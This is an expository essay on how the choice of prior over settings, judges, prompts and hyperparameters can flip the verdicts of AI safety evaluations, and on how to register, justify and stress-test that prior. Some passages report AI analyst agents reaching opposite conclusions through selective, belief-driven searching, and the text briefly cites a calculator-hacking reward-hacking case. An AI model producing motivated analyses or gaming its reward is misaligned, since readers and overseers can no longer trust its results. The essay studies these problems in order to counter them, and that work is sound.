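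The actual reversals between GLM-5 and Sonnet were small, though. GLM-5 had the lower rate under two sets, by at most 1.8 points, while Sonnet had it under nine, by up to 7.2. An evaluator who favoured the set most flattering to GLM-5, and weighted the other 11 equally, would have to give that set more than 55 per cent of the weight to put GLM-5 ahead. (Sonnet was judging its own replies, which may have helped it.)

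Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions are most accurate, so a wide range here means the harmful rate is poorly measured. Choosing better weights for the 12 sets wouldn't fix that, for the same reason that averaging over judges doesn't remove an error they share.

Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The harmful rate on these requests moved by 39.6 points across the 12 sets, while the rate in every other category moved by at most 5.4. An evaluator concerned mainly with weapons and hacking would give copyright little weight, so the judge's instructions would affect their average much less. The weights on request categories can therefore determine how much the weights on judge instructions matter.

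Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that models were also weakest on copyright prompts when he varied the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled the 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying.

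Between 18 and 28 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 5.1 per cent across seeds at temperature 0 to 23.6 per cent at temperature 1. In a closer look at that model, 89 per cent of the copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label. The figure was 22 per cent for hacking prompts and zero for self-harm prompts. (Larsen took many of his prompts from HarmBench, so his result doesn't independently confirm Zhang's.)

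Averages are more stable than these figures suggest, because a single odd label in 20 counts as a flip. On average, only 3.5 to 6.2 per cent of the replies to a prompt departed from that prompt's most common label, and departures towards refusal and towards compliance partly cancel. Inconsistent labelling by the judge also caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0.

Nobody chooses a seed for its effect on safety, so the evaluator doesn't need to defend a prior over seeds and can draw more of them until the average is stable. But the company that runs the model usually sets the temperature, so the evaluator should test at the company's value. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one reply matched the majority label 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

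*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows that changes in individual verdicts can nearly cancel in the overall score. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, using eight sets of judging instructions. When Yorke reran the default set unchanged, 21.2 per cent of the verdicts changed, but the overall score moved by about a point. Of the 105 prompts whose verdict changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

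Whether the judge reasoned before giving its verdict did affect Yorke's overall result. On a scale where 50 is a tie, GPT-4.1 mini averaged between 53.0 and 53.9 in the four sets with reasoning, and between 49.4 and 49.9 in the four without. Weighting all eight sets equally gives about 51.5, a narrow win for GPT-4.1 mini that comes entirely from the sets with reasoning. An evaluator who dropped those sets would call the models level.

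### Typos, paraphrases and scoring

Users' prompts vary in more ways than the prompts in most test sets. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions in standard benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, without changing their meaning, and tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. A single change altered the ranking of the open models in 63 per cent of cases.

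That figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places. Without worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlation with the original order ranged from about 0.63 after padding with quotation marks or new lines to about 0.91 after changes such as extra spaces around punctuation. Some changes disturb the ranking much more than others, so the verdict depends on which changes the evaluator includes and how much weight each one gets.

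The size of the losses also depended on the kind of change. The next table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The last row applies made-up weights to those results.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 9.4 | 6.5 |
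| Padding, such as quotation marks or new lines | 21.6 | 1.9 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| Paraphrase | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Average, equal weights | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| Average, 90% paraphrase and 10% word-level changes | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Llama loses more than four times as much accuracy as Opus with equal weights, but the two are equally robust with the other weights. Real users reword questions more often than they surround them with quotation marks, so the equal-weights average probably exaggerates Llama's weakness in ordinary use. It may be accurate for a developer whose software adds padding to every prompt.

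Paraphrasing hurt at least one model, GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that their paraphrases may have been unusually easy. GPT-4o wrote them, and a language model may tidy up a question in ways that help another language model. Usage logs would supply more realistic wordings and their frequencies.

Hua and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that models are as sensitive as such results suggest. In their tests, most of the apparent sensitivity to prompt templates disappeared when a judge model replaced rigid scoring. A better scoring program can also remove it. On the MATH benchmark, where the scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, the average rank correlation between templates was already 0.96, and using the judge model did not change it.

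Scoring doesn't explain all of the variation, however. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using the judge model raised the average correlation among four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Adding three commercial models raised it to 0.90, but wide gaps in ability between models make any ranking easier to reproduce. An evaluator choosing among similar models would still have to worry about the templates.

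The findings of Hua and colleagues agree with those of Romanou and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest. Hua and colleagues varied the wording of instructions and the format of answers, and Romanou and colleagues also found that most models handled paraphrases well. Typos and padding, which Hua and colleagues didn't test, caused most of the losses in *Brittlebench*. Romanou and colleagues asked for the letter of the right option on the multiple-choice questions, so failures to answer in that form may account for some of the losses.

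A judge model is also a weaker remedy in safety tests. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer and asked whether a reply matched it, but Zhang's judge had to decide what counts as harmful, and its verdicts changed with the wording of its instructions. A judge can still be better than detecting refusals by keywords, which Gringras calculates would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

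### From a model's score to a method's effect

Gringras, Zhang, Larsen, and Romanou and colleagues all measured models rather than safety methods. A safety method's performance function is a difference between two scores, so some of the variation can cancel.

Suppose a method lowers the true rate of harmful replies from 30 to 10 per cent. A judge that catches 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones would record a fall from 28.4 to 10.8 per cent. A stricter judge that catches 95 per cent and wrongly flags 20 per cent would record a fall from 42.5 to 27.5 per cent. With the method on, the two recorded rates differ by 16.7 points, but the recorded reductions, 17.6 and 15.0 points, differ by only 2.6. A swing as large as Zhang's might therefore matter little when comparing methods.

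Variation across configurations doesn't cancel when the method's benefit depends on the configuration. For example, a bare model might comply with harmful requests equally often whether or not they contain typos, while a filter trained on clean text catches only the requests without typos. The model's scores would then be stable across the two configurations, but the filter's effect would vary widely. Studies of bare models can't establish whether this situation is more common than one in which the variation cancels.

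Studies that run a safety method over many of its own settings could show whether the prior changes the verdict, but few exist. None seems to score a method across its whole configuration space and compare the averages under two defensible priors. The nearest examples come from unlearning and from activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations. There seem to be no comparable studies of safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse.

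*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes an unusually large search, with 100 configurations of each unlearning method and five seeds per configuration. A plain average would still be hard to interpret, because the range of learning rates differed between methods. For gradient ascent, the researchers combined each of ten learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, with each of ten training lengths. For two of the other methods, they tried only the learning rates 0.00001 and 0.00002 and varied another setting instead. If all 100 configurations had equal weight, the average for gradient ascent would therefore include learning rates up to five times as high as the highest used for those two methods.

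Most searches are smaller and divide configurations less evenly among methods. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) trained 150 configurations of ten methods. Gradient ascent got three and several other methods got nine, and the total implies that at least one method got 27 or more. Comparing the methods' best results would therefore favour those with more configurations.

A plain average over such runs can also imply an unintended prior. For most of the tests in *Forget What Comes Next*, the researchers widened each method's hyperparameter ranges until the runs went from barely changing the model to reaching the target level of forgetting, then added values wherever a small change in a hyperparameter sharply changed the results. This is a sensible way to map the trade-off between forgetting and usefulness, which is what they report. But weighting those runs equally would give extra weight to the regions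 where performance changes fastest, much as the Jeffreys prior does, and too little to any broad plateau where the method works reliably.

The limited evidence suggests that unlearning methods resemble method A more than method B. Chew and colleagues found that many untuned configurations removed as much of the knowledge a model should have kept as of the knowledge it should have lost. The best configurations, found by a separate search for each method, did much better. The choice between a uniform prior and one concentrated on tuned settings would therefore greatly affect a method's average. Chew and colleagues studied models that handle images as well as text, and they think unlearning is harder in these models than in text-only ones, where the gap between tuned and untuned configurations may therefore be smaller.

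Cost helps explain why researchers seldom measure the whole configuration space. According to *Learning What to Forget*, one full evaluation costs about $180 in judge-model fees alone. At that price, scoring 100 configurations would cost $18,000 per method, before training costs. The researchers tuned each method on a cheaper stand-in and kept the full evaluation for the final settings. A cheaper score could also give a first look at how f varies, provided someone checks it against the full evaluation at several configurations, including bad ones.

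Steering takes less compute to study because it needs no retraining, yet *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning. Too little strength fails to change the model's behaviour, and too much damages its performance. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) tested strengths from −10 to 10 on two Llama models, because the models wrote gibberish beyond that range. The researchers kept the strength at 1 or −1 when they varied the layer at which they added the vector. This gives one curve for strength and another for layer, but averaging over both would also require scores for combinations that neither curve includes.

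For steering, the weights on target behaviours may matter more than those on settings. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering vectors built from several types of prompt on many datasets, each covering a different behaviour. Every type of prompt shifted behaviour in the intended direction on average, and the types performed similarly, so reweighting them would change little. But 29 to 43 per cent of individual examples moved the wrong way, and about half did on the six datasets where steering worked worst.

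Tuning the strength probably won't fix this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes the failures mainly to training examples whose shifts point in inconsistent directions, rather than to differences in the size of those shifts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which many behaviours could not be steered at any layer or strength. For those behaviours, every prior over layers and strengths gives an average effect near zero. An evaluator who mixes them with behaviours that respond well can make steering look useful or useless by changing the proportions.

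## Showing that a prior was not chosen to suit the result

An author who has seen the scores of methods A and B can make either one win by changing the prior, and can give a respectable reason for each change. Equal weights on the five strength settings put B ahead. Each of three small changes puts A ahead:

| Prior | Stated reason | Method A | Method B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on settings 1 to 5 | Treat all settings alike | 11.0 | 15.6 | B, by 4.6 |
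| 40% on setting 3, 15% on each of the others | Operators tend to pick the middle | 18.25 | 16.2 | A, by 2.05 |
| Equal weights on settings 3 to 5 | Weak settings are not worth running | 16.3 | 16.0 | A, by 0.3 |
| Equal weights on 1, 2, 2.9, 3, 3.1, 4 and 5 | Test finer steps near the default | 19.3 | 16.3 | A, by 3.0 |

(The last row assumes that strengths of 2.9 and 3.1 score the same as 3.) If setting 3 had 30 per cent of the weight instead of 40, and the other settings shared the rest equally, B would lead by 1.3 points, and few readers could say which of the two weights is more sensible. B's supporters could also choose weights to suit their case. Equal weights on settings 2 to 4 give an exact tie, but adding setting 1 or setting 5, which they could justify as making the range more complete, puts B ahead by about 3 points.

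The stated reasons are all plausible, so a reader can't tell from them whether the author chose the prior to suit the result. The reader needs to know whether the author would have chosen the same prior if the scores had been different.

### Searches that support opposite conclusions

Honest researchers can mislead themselves in the same way. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, reproduced the disputed result that SGD outperforms Adam. They trained an image classifier with each optimiser, trying a range of learning rates but leaving Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, and SGD performed better. When they also varied ε, a constant in Adam's update formula, the optimisers performed about equally well. A significance test would not have helped, because it only compares results from the chosen search range.

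Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead a reader. The demon can choose the search ranges and random seeds, rerun searches and delete unwelcome records, but has limited computing time t. A comparison is deceptive if t is enough time for the demon to convince the reader that SGD beats Adam, and also enough to convince the reader of the opposite. Cooper and colleagues consider what the demon could do, without assigning probabilities, because they see no reasonable way to say how likely a researcher is to pick one range over another.

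Their defence is a rule for the reader. Accept only a single record of K × R randomly drawn configurations, split it into R groups of K, and believe a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that the demon can't produce both conclusions if

R ≥ √(t e^(γK) / K)

where e^γ is the largest factor by which any two permitted search distributions can differ in the weight they give a configuration.

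An honest researcher needs more trials when the permitted distributions can differ by a larger factor. Suppose the demon has time for 10,000 trials and each group contains 10. If everyone has agreed on one distribution, the factor is 1 and the researcher needs 32 groups, or 320 trials. At a factor of 1.1, the researcher needs 510 trials. At a factor of 2, the researcher needs 10,120, which is more than the demon has. The three original priors for methods A and B differ by a factor of up to 4. An author who drops a setting gives it zero weight, which makes the factor infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply.

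The defence therefore works well against lucky seeds and repeated attempts, but it is practical only when people already nearly agree on the prior. Cooper and colleagues also point out that it guarantees consistent conclusions, which may still be false.

In the optimiser comparison, a looser version required a large majority instead of unanimity, and 78.8 per cent of 10,000 resamples supported the conclusion that SGD does not beat Adam. A reader would accept that conclusion with a threshold of 75 per cent but draw no conclusion with a threshold of 80 per cent. An author could also adjust this threshold after seeing the results.

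Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to explain how they chose their ranges, and to extend each range until performance starts to drop. This is good advice for a search that keeps only the best result, since a few bad settings barely affect the outcome. But bad settings lower a plain average, so a supporter of a rival method could use the same advice to justify a range that is too wide.

### One model, 28 fairness scores

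An author can also change the verdict while keeping the method's settings fixed. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts from US census data whether someone has public health insurance. They scored each version's fairness between racial groups from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair). The score is the largest gap between groups in either of two rates: how often the model correctly predicts coverage for people who have it, and how often it wrongly predicts coverage for people who don't.

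They then computed this score in 28 ways. They compared either all the racial groups with one another or the largest group with everyone else, kept or dropped some small groups, and used either the whole test population or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model, chosen because its spread was typical, scored 0.638 on the full comparison and a perfect 0 on another.

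Very small groups probably account for part of this spread, because a rate calculated from a handful of people can easily be 0 or 100 per cent. Simson and colleagues also strongly discourage some of the options they tested, such as leaving out minorities. But each option resembles something that researchers do, and an author could report only the perfect score without falsifying anything. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking" and recommend publishing the complete results.

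### AI analysts

Running many analyses used to take a lot of work, which limited how many an author could try. AI agents have made it quick and cheap, as Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) show in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to be rigorous and asked none for a particular answer. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

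On the immigration question, the average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection to people's attitudes.

Across four questions, a separate AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers with statistical training passed 31 of a sample of 40. Both the AI and human reviewers saw only the chosen analysis, and nothing was obviously wrong with it. Similarly, a reviewer who sees one sensible prior cannot tell whether the author tried thirty others.

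In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that a belief alone had less effect. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed their conclusions only modestly. But between agents told it was implausible and agents openly encouraged to hunt for supporting results, the share that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, even among runs that passed an audit. The amount of searching may explain why the two studies disagree. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round and diverged as they tried more models.

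### Registering the prior

The obvious defence is to publish the prior before running the evaluation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the sampling strategy and the decision criteria, along with the kinds of harm to be tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. (Read literally, a developer could earn full credit by admitting that it hadn't.)

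Few researchers do any of this. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues do not require registration, and Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent" in safety evaluation.

Registration prevents an author from changing the prior after the registered runs, but the author could still have chosen it after seeing earlier runs. Method A's designer has probably run it hundreds of times and knows that setting 3 works. The designer could register a prior with 40 per cent on setting 3, run the official evaluation the next day and truthfully say that the prior came first. Registration is much stronger evidence when the evaluation uses a model that nobody has tried the method on yet.

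Authors also sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who commits to a flexible estimator, finds the estimate too noisy to be useful, and switches to one that makes stronger assumptions. Gringras listed 29 analytic choices in advance and reported where the choices he made deviated from the list.

New usage logs are a good reason to change the weights in a prior over configurations, but a disappointing score is not. Either way, the author can report the average under both the registered and revised priors so that readers can see how much the change helped the method.

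### Letting someone else choose

An outsider with no stake in the result can choose the prior instead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that only independent evaluation deals with the developer's conflict of interest, which better methods can't remove. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) would reserve independent assessment for cases where the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested or the institution's incentives threaten a credible review. The evaluation of a serious safety method could easily meet all three conditions.

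The outsider should settle the prior before seeing any scores. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, built a system that separates the jobs this way. To check a published study, one AI agent lists the analytic choices its authors could have made. A second agent rejects invalid options before any estimate has been computed, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the work. In three of the ten studies checked, the second agent rejected the option the study had used for its main result.

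This could mean that either the authors or the agent chose badly. An outsider often understands a method less well than its designer, and may rule out the only settings at which the method makes sense. Gao and Xiao also found that different AI models have lasting preferences for particular measures, so an AI agent that replaces the author brings its own habits to the choice.

Asking several experts makes the prior depend less on any one of them. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan helped develop a widely used procedure for this, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. Experts first write down their judgements privately. They then discuss their reasons with a facilitator and try to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

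The private stage matters because people copy each other, and AI agents do too. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data. Written reviews from other agents barely changed how much their estimates varied. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports brought their estimates much closer together, mostly because they imitated those reports.

One way to collect the private judgements is to give each expert 20 chips to spread over the five strength settings, according to where they expect harmful requests to arrive:

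| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | A, by 2.1 |
| Expert 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | B, by 4.6 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 1 | A, by 12.05 |
| All 60 chips | 7 | 10 | 26 | 10 | 7 | A, by 3.2 |

If the organiser had not invited expert 3, the remaining 40 chips would put B ahead by 1.25 points. An organiser who can guess the experts' opinions can therefore pick a panel that gives the result they want. Both sides should have a say in who is on the panel, and the organiser should publish every expert's private answer.

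Evaluators can use a formula to handle duplicate settings. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) and *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) develop weights that shrink as an item gains near-copies. Under such a formula, strengths of 2.9, 3 and 3.1 would share roughly the weight of one setting, and B would be ahead again. The formula requires an agreed measure of distance, so the choice of scale matters again. On a logarithmic scale, settings 4 and 5 are much closer together than settings 1 and 2, so the strong settings would lose weight even though nobody had duplicated them.

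### Equal treatment and realistic settings

An author can also favour a method by giving it a better-informed prior than its rival. Suppose method A's rival removes 44 points at setting 2 and 3.75 points at every other setting. If the author puts 70 per cent of A's weight on its best setting but weights the rival's settings equally, A wins 29.25 points to 11.8. If the rival also gets 70 per cent on its best setting, it wins 31.9 to 29.25. Researchers put Adam at a similar disadvantage when they tuned the learning rate but left ε at its default.

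The remedy is to build both priors by the same procedure, for example by letting each method's designer do the same number of runs on the same practice models before fixing the prior's weights. This still favours an older method whose users have spent years learning which settings work well. But operators benefit from that experience too, so an evaluator who wants to forecast how the methods will perform in use shouldn't remove the advantage.

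Another check is to draw configurations from the prior and see whether they look like ones that people would run. Miao and colleagues did something like this for data analyses. They pooled 4,392 analyses by their agents that had passed review and compared them with 897 that human teams had reported on the same immigration question. About 80 per cent of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents had also used.

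They then used the pool to measure how unusual each human result was. Their *m-value* is the share of results in the pool that are at least as extreme as the reported result in the same direction, doubled to allow for both directions. If human teams had reported typical analyses from the pool, 5 per cent of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. But 13.5 per cent did, which Miao and colleagues interpret as a sign of selective reporting.

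It could also mean that the pool is wrong. A fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. The pool also includes every acceptable model the agents fitted, while the humans reported only the ones they thought worth reporting. Miao and colleagues say that an m-value is always relative to a declared distribution over analyses. A reader who suspects that a prior was chosen to suit the result could therefore suspect the same of that distribution.

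To catch the manipulation of methods A and B, the evaluator has to compare the prior's weights with how often harmful requests arrive at each setting. Checking configurations one at a time would miss it, because operators use all five settings and every draw would look realistic whether setting 3 had 20 per cent of the weight or 70. Even a small sample helps. If 35 of 50 randomly chosen harmful requests arrived at setting 3, a prior that gave it 20 per cent would be hard to defend as a forecast.

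### Declaring and justifying the prior

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require AI developers to list and justify each assumption behind their safety evaluations. They propose that outside experts review the justifications, and that development stop if the experts find them inadequate. The paper mainly concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, where developers assume, for example, that they have thought of every way a model could cause harm and that the tests capture the model's best performance.

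A prior over configurations is an assumption, and leaving a configuration out amounts to assuming that it doesn't matter. To defend the prior, Method A's developer would have to write something like "70 per cent of harmful requests arrive at setting 3" and show the logs. A competitor could then dispute the logs, which is more useful than arguing about whether the developer is honest.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions they list, particularly those about AI systems that act on their own. They still support running the evaluations, but object to citing them as proof of safety. For high-risk systems, they want development to continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability.

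Almost no prior over configurations could meet that standard, and a company choosing between two safety methods has to pick one or go without. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* offers a more workable standard, under which action can be justified without a uniquely identified explanation, and the evidence required depends on how severe and reversible the errors would be and on what the alternatives are. By this standard, the company needs good evidence that setting 3 receives more than roughly a third of harmful requests, since A comes out ahead above that share, but it doesn't have to prove that the share is exactly 70 per cent.

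Some justifications have to stay private. Barnett and Thiergart would withhold details that might alert attackers to new methods, and usage logs contain people's conversations. The public then has to trust whoever reviewed the evidence, so the reviewer's independence matters most in these cases.

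## Measuring and reporting dependence on the prior

Once the runs are finished, trying another prior takes almost no extra work. An evaluator can compute the averages under their own prior and any that a critic proposes, and can publish the scores so that readers can try theirs. This needs only one file, with a row for each run that records the method, configuration, request, judge, and results with the method on and off.

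An evaluation should test both methods on the same requests. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating the gap between two models from paired answers can be more precise than scoring each model separately and subtracting. If each method's measured reduction has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points on separate requests. On shared requests, with a correlation of 0.5 between the measurements, it is 5 points, so half as many runs give the same precision.

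### Reweighting the stored runs

Suppose the evaluator runs method A 100 times, 20 times at each strength setting. To estimate its average under a prior π, the evaluator gives each run the weight

w = π(c) / n(c)

where n(c) is the number of runs at that run's configuration c. The estimate is then the sum of every run's score multiplied by its weight. Under equal weights, each run counts for 1 per cent. Under the deployment distribution, each run at setting 3 counts for 3.5 per cent, each run at settings 2 and 4 for 0.5 per cent, and each run at settings 1 and 5 for 0.25 per cent. Method A's average rises from 11.0 to 29.25 points without any new runs.

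The new average is less precise, because 20 runs now carry 70 per cent of the weight. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

effective sample size = 1 / Σ w²

People read the effective sample size as the number of draws from the target distribution that would give an equally precise estimate (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018, *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*). The squared deployment weights sum to 0.02575, so the 100 uniform runs are equivalent to about 39 draws from the deployment distribution. They are equivalent to about 85 draws from the designer's prior. With a standard deviation of 5 points per run, the standard error of method A's average is 0.5 points under equal weights and 0.8 under the deployment weights.

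The evaluator can recover the lost precision with fewer extra runs by adding them at the most heavily weighted settings. Another 36 runs at setting 3 would raise the effective sample size under the deployment weights to 100. Reaching the same size by spreading the extra runs equally across settings would take about 158.

Survey statisticians use the same formula for samples in which some groups count more than others. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for such samples, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. Method A's results violate this assumption, since the runs with the largest weights have the highest scores. The figure of 39 is still right because the evaluator fixed the number of runs at each setting and the noise is the same at every setting.

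If the evaluator instead picks each run's setting at random, chance also affects how often each setting comes up, and the formula is only a rough guide. For method A with no measurement noise, 100 random uniform draws would be worth about 75 draws from the deployment distribution, by the usual large-sample approximation. Elvira and colleagues criticise the formula because it ignores the scores, and so gives the same answer for an average that the runs estimate well as for one they estimate very badly.

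With a large configuration space, a handful of runs may carry most of the weight. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to the largest weights and uses the curve's shape parameter, k̂, as a warning. When k̂ is above 0.5, the ordinary effective sample size is highly unreliable, but the paper's smoothed version remains useful up to about 0.7.

### Configurations that nobody ran

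Reweighting can't supply a score for a configuration that has no runs, and the effective sample size won't show that the configuration is missing. For example, an evaluator might spread the 100 runs equally over settings 1, 2, 4 and 5 and skip setting 3. If the software then rescales the remaining deployment weights to sum to one, method A's average comes out at 4.2 points instead of 29.25, yet the effective sample size is 90 out of a possible 100.

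The evaluator should therefore add up the prior weight on configurations with no runs, which is 70 per cent here. The four tested settings contribute 1.25 points to method A's average. If the reduction at the untested setting 3 could be anything from 0 to 50 points, the average could be anything from 1.25 to 36.25. It would be honest to report that range, but better to run setting 3.

Zhang and colleagues state the requirement formally for a deployment-weighted benchmark score. Every kind of question that occurs in deployment must also occur in the benchmark, and the ratio between its two frequencies must be known and bounded. They also assume that the model does equally well on a given kind of question in the benchmark and in deployment. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking failed mainly because this assumption did not hold. The deployment-weighted score is a theoretical result that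 Zhang and colleagues did not test experimentally.

A sensible plan is to test a wide range of configurations, with more runs near the expected ones. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) recommends using a distribution of this shape for a related problem and then checking how the results respond to changes in it. If a critic wants to give unusual settings more weight, the wide range means there are some runs at those settings to reweight.

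### Tipping points

A *tipping point* is the smallest change in the prior that reverses the conclusion. Its size depends on how one measures the change, so the evaluator should name the measure.

With a contamination class, the measure is the share ε of the prior in doubt. Method B leads by 1.2 points under the designer's prior, and A leads by 22 at setting 3, its only winning setting. Moving the doubtful share there produces a tie when

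−1.2 (1 − ε) + 22 ε = 0

which gives ε = 1.2/23.2, or 5.2 per cent. This raises the weight on setting 3 from 30 to 33.6 per cent.

Most readers will find it easier to think about the share of harmful requests at setting 3. If the other four settings divide the rest equally, A leads once setting 3 has more than 33.8 per cent. Dividing the rest differently changes this threshold only slightly. It is 31.3 per cent if the rest all goes to setting 4, where B's lead is smallest, and 35.3 per cent if it all goes to settings 1 and 2, where B's lead is largest. So B leads whenever setting 3 has less than 31 per cent of the weight, and A leads whenever it has more than 36 per cent, even if people disagree about the other four weights.

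Such a simple answer won't exist when many configurations favour each method. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, offer a more general measure. They look for the closest distribution at which a result changes sign, with distance measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The *s-value* is e^(−D) for that closest distribution. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. If Z is the score of A minus the score of B, the s-value is the smallest value of

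E[e^(λZ)]

over all numbers λ, where E is the average under the original prior. The closest prior that produces a tie multiplies each weight by e^(λZ), using the λ that gives the minimum, and rescales. For the designer's prior, this also puts 33.6 per cent on setting 3.

| Starting prior | Ahead | Contamination that produces a tie | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | B, by 4.6 | 17% | 0.95 |
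| Designer's | B, by 1.2 | 5.2% | 0.997 |
| Deployment | A, by 12.05 | 50% | 0.76 |

Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but say the threshold should depend on how much shift to expect. The s-values for all three priors exceed 0.6, even for the deployment distribution, where half the weight would have to be wrong to change the result. For a choice between two methods, the share at setting 3 is more useful than a general threshold because someone can compare it with a usage log.

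A tipping point can also be reported for a single method that has to meet a minimum standard. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) defines a system's stability as the smallest shift that pushes its performance past an acceptable limit, and argues that people find it easier to choose a limit than a size of shift in advance. If an operator needs a reduction of at least 12 points, method A fails under the designer's prior once contamination exceeds 23 per cent. Method B meets the requirement at any level of contamination, because its worst score is 14.

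### Power-scaling

An evaluator may trust the general shape of the designer's prior but doubt how strongly it favours the middle settings. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, test this kind of doubt in Bayesian analyses by raising the prior to a power α. Applied to a prior over configurations, the new weights are

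π_α(c) = π(c)^α / Σ π(c)^α

where the sum runs over all configurations. Values of α above 1 sharpen the prior, and values below 1 flatten it. Squaring the designer's weights gives 0.01, 0.0625, 0.09, 0.0625 and 0.01, which add up to 0.235. Dividing by that total puts 38 per cent on setting 3 and reverses the verdict:

| α | Weight on setting 3 | Method A | Method B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
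| 0.5 | 25% | 13.1 | 15.9 | B, by 2.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 15.0 | 16.2 | B, by 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 34% | 16.4 | 16.4 | Tie |
| 2 | 38% | 18.2 | 16.6 | A, by 1.6 |

Kallioinen and colleagues mostly keep α close to 1 and measure how fast a result changes per doubling of α. For an average over configurations, this rate is ln 2 times the covariance, under the prior, between the log weight and the score. At α = 1, the rate is 2.5 points per doubling for method A and 0.3 for method B. B's 1.2-point lead is therefore small compared with the effect of a designer being somewhat more or less confident.

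The test is mainly meant to catch priors that are strong by accident. In one example, a regression predicted body fat from thirteen measurements, with the same prior on every coefficient. Wrist circumference varies far less than abdomen circumference (variances of 0.83 and 102.65), so a prior that was loose for the abdomen coefficient was tight for the wrist coefficient. Rescaling the priors moved the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86. The same accident can happen when an evaluator uses one range for two hyperparameters on different scales.

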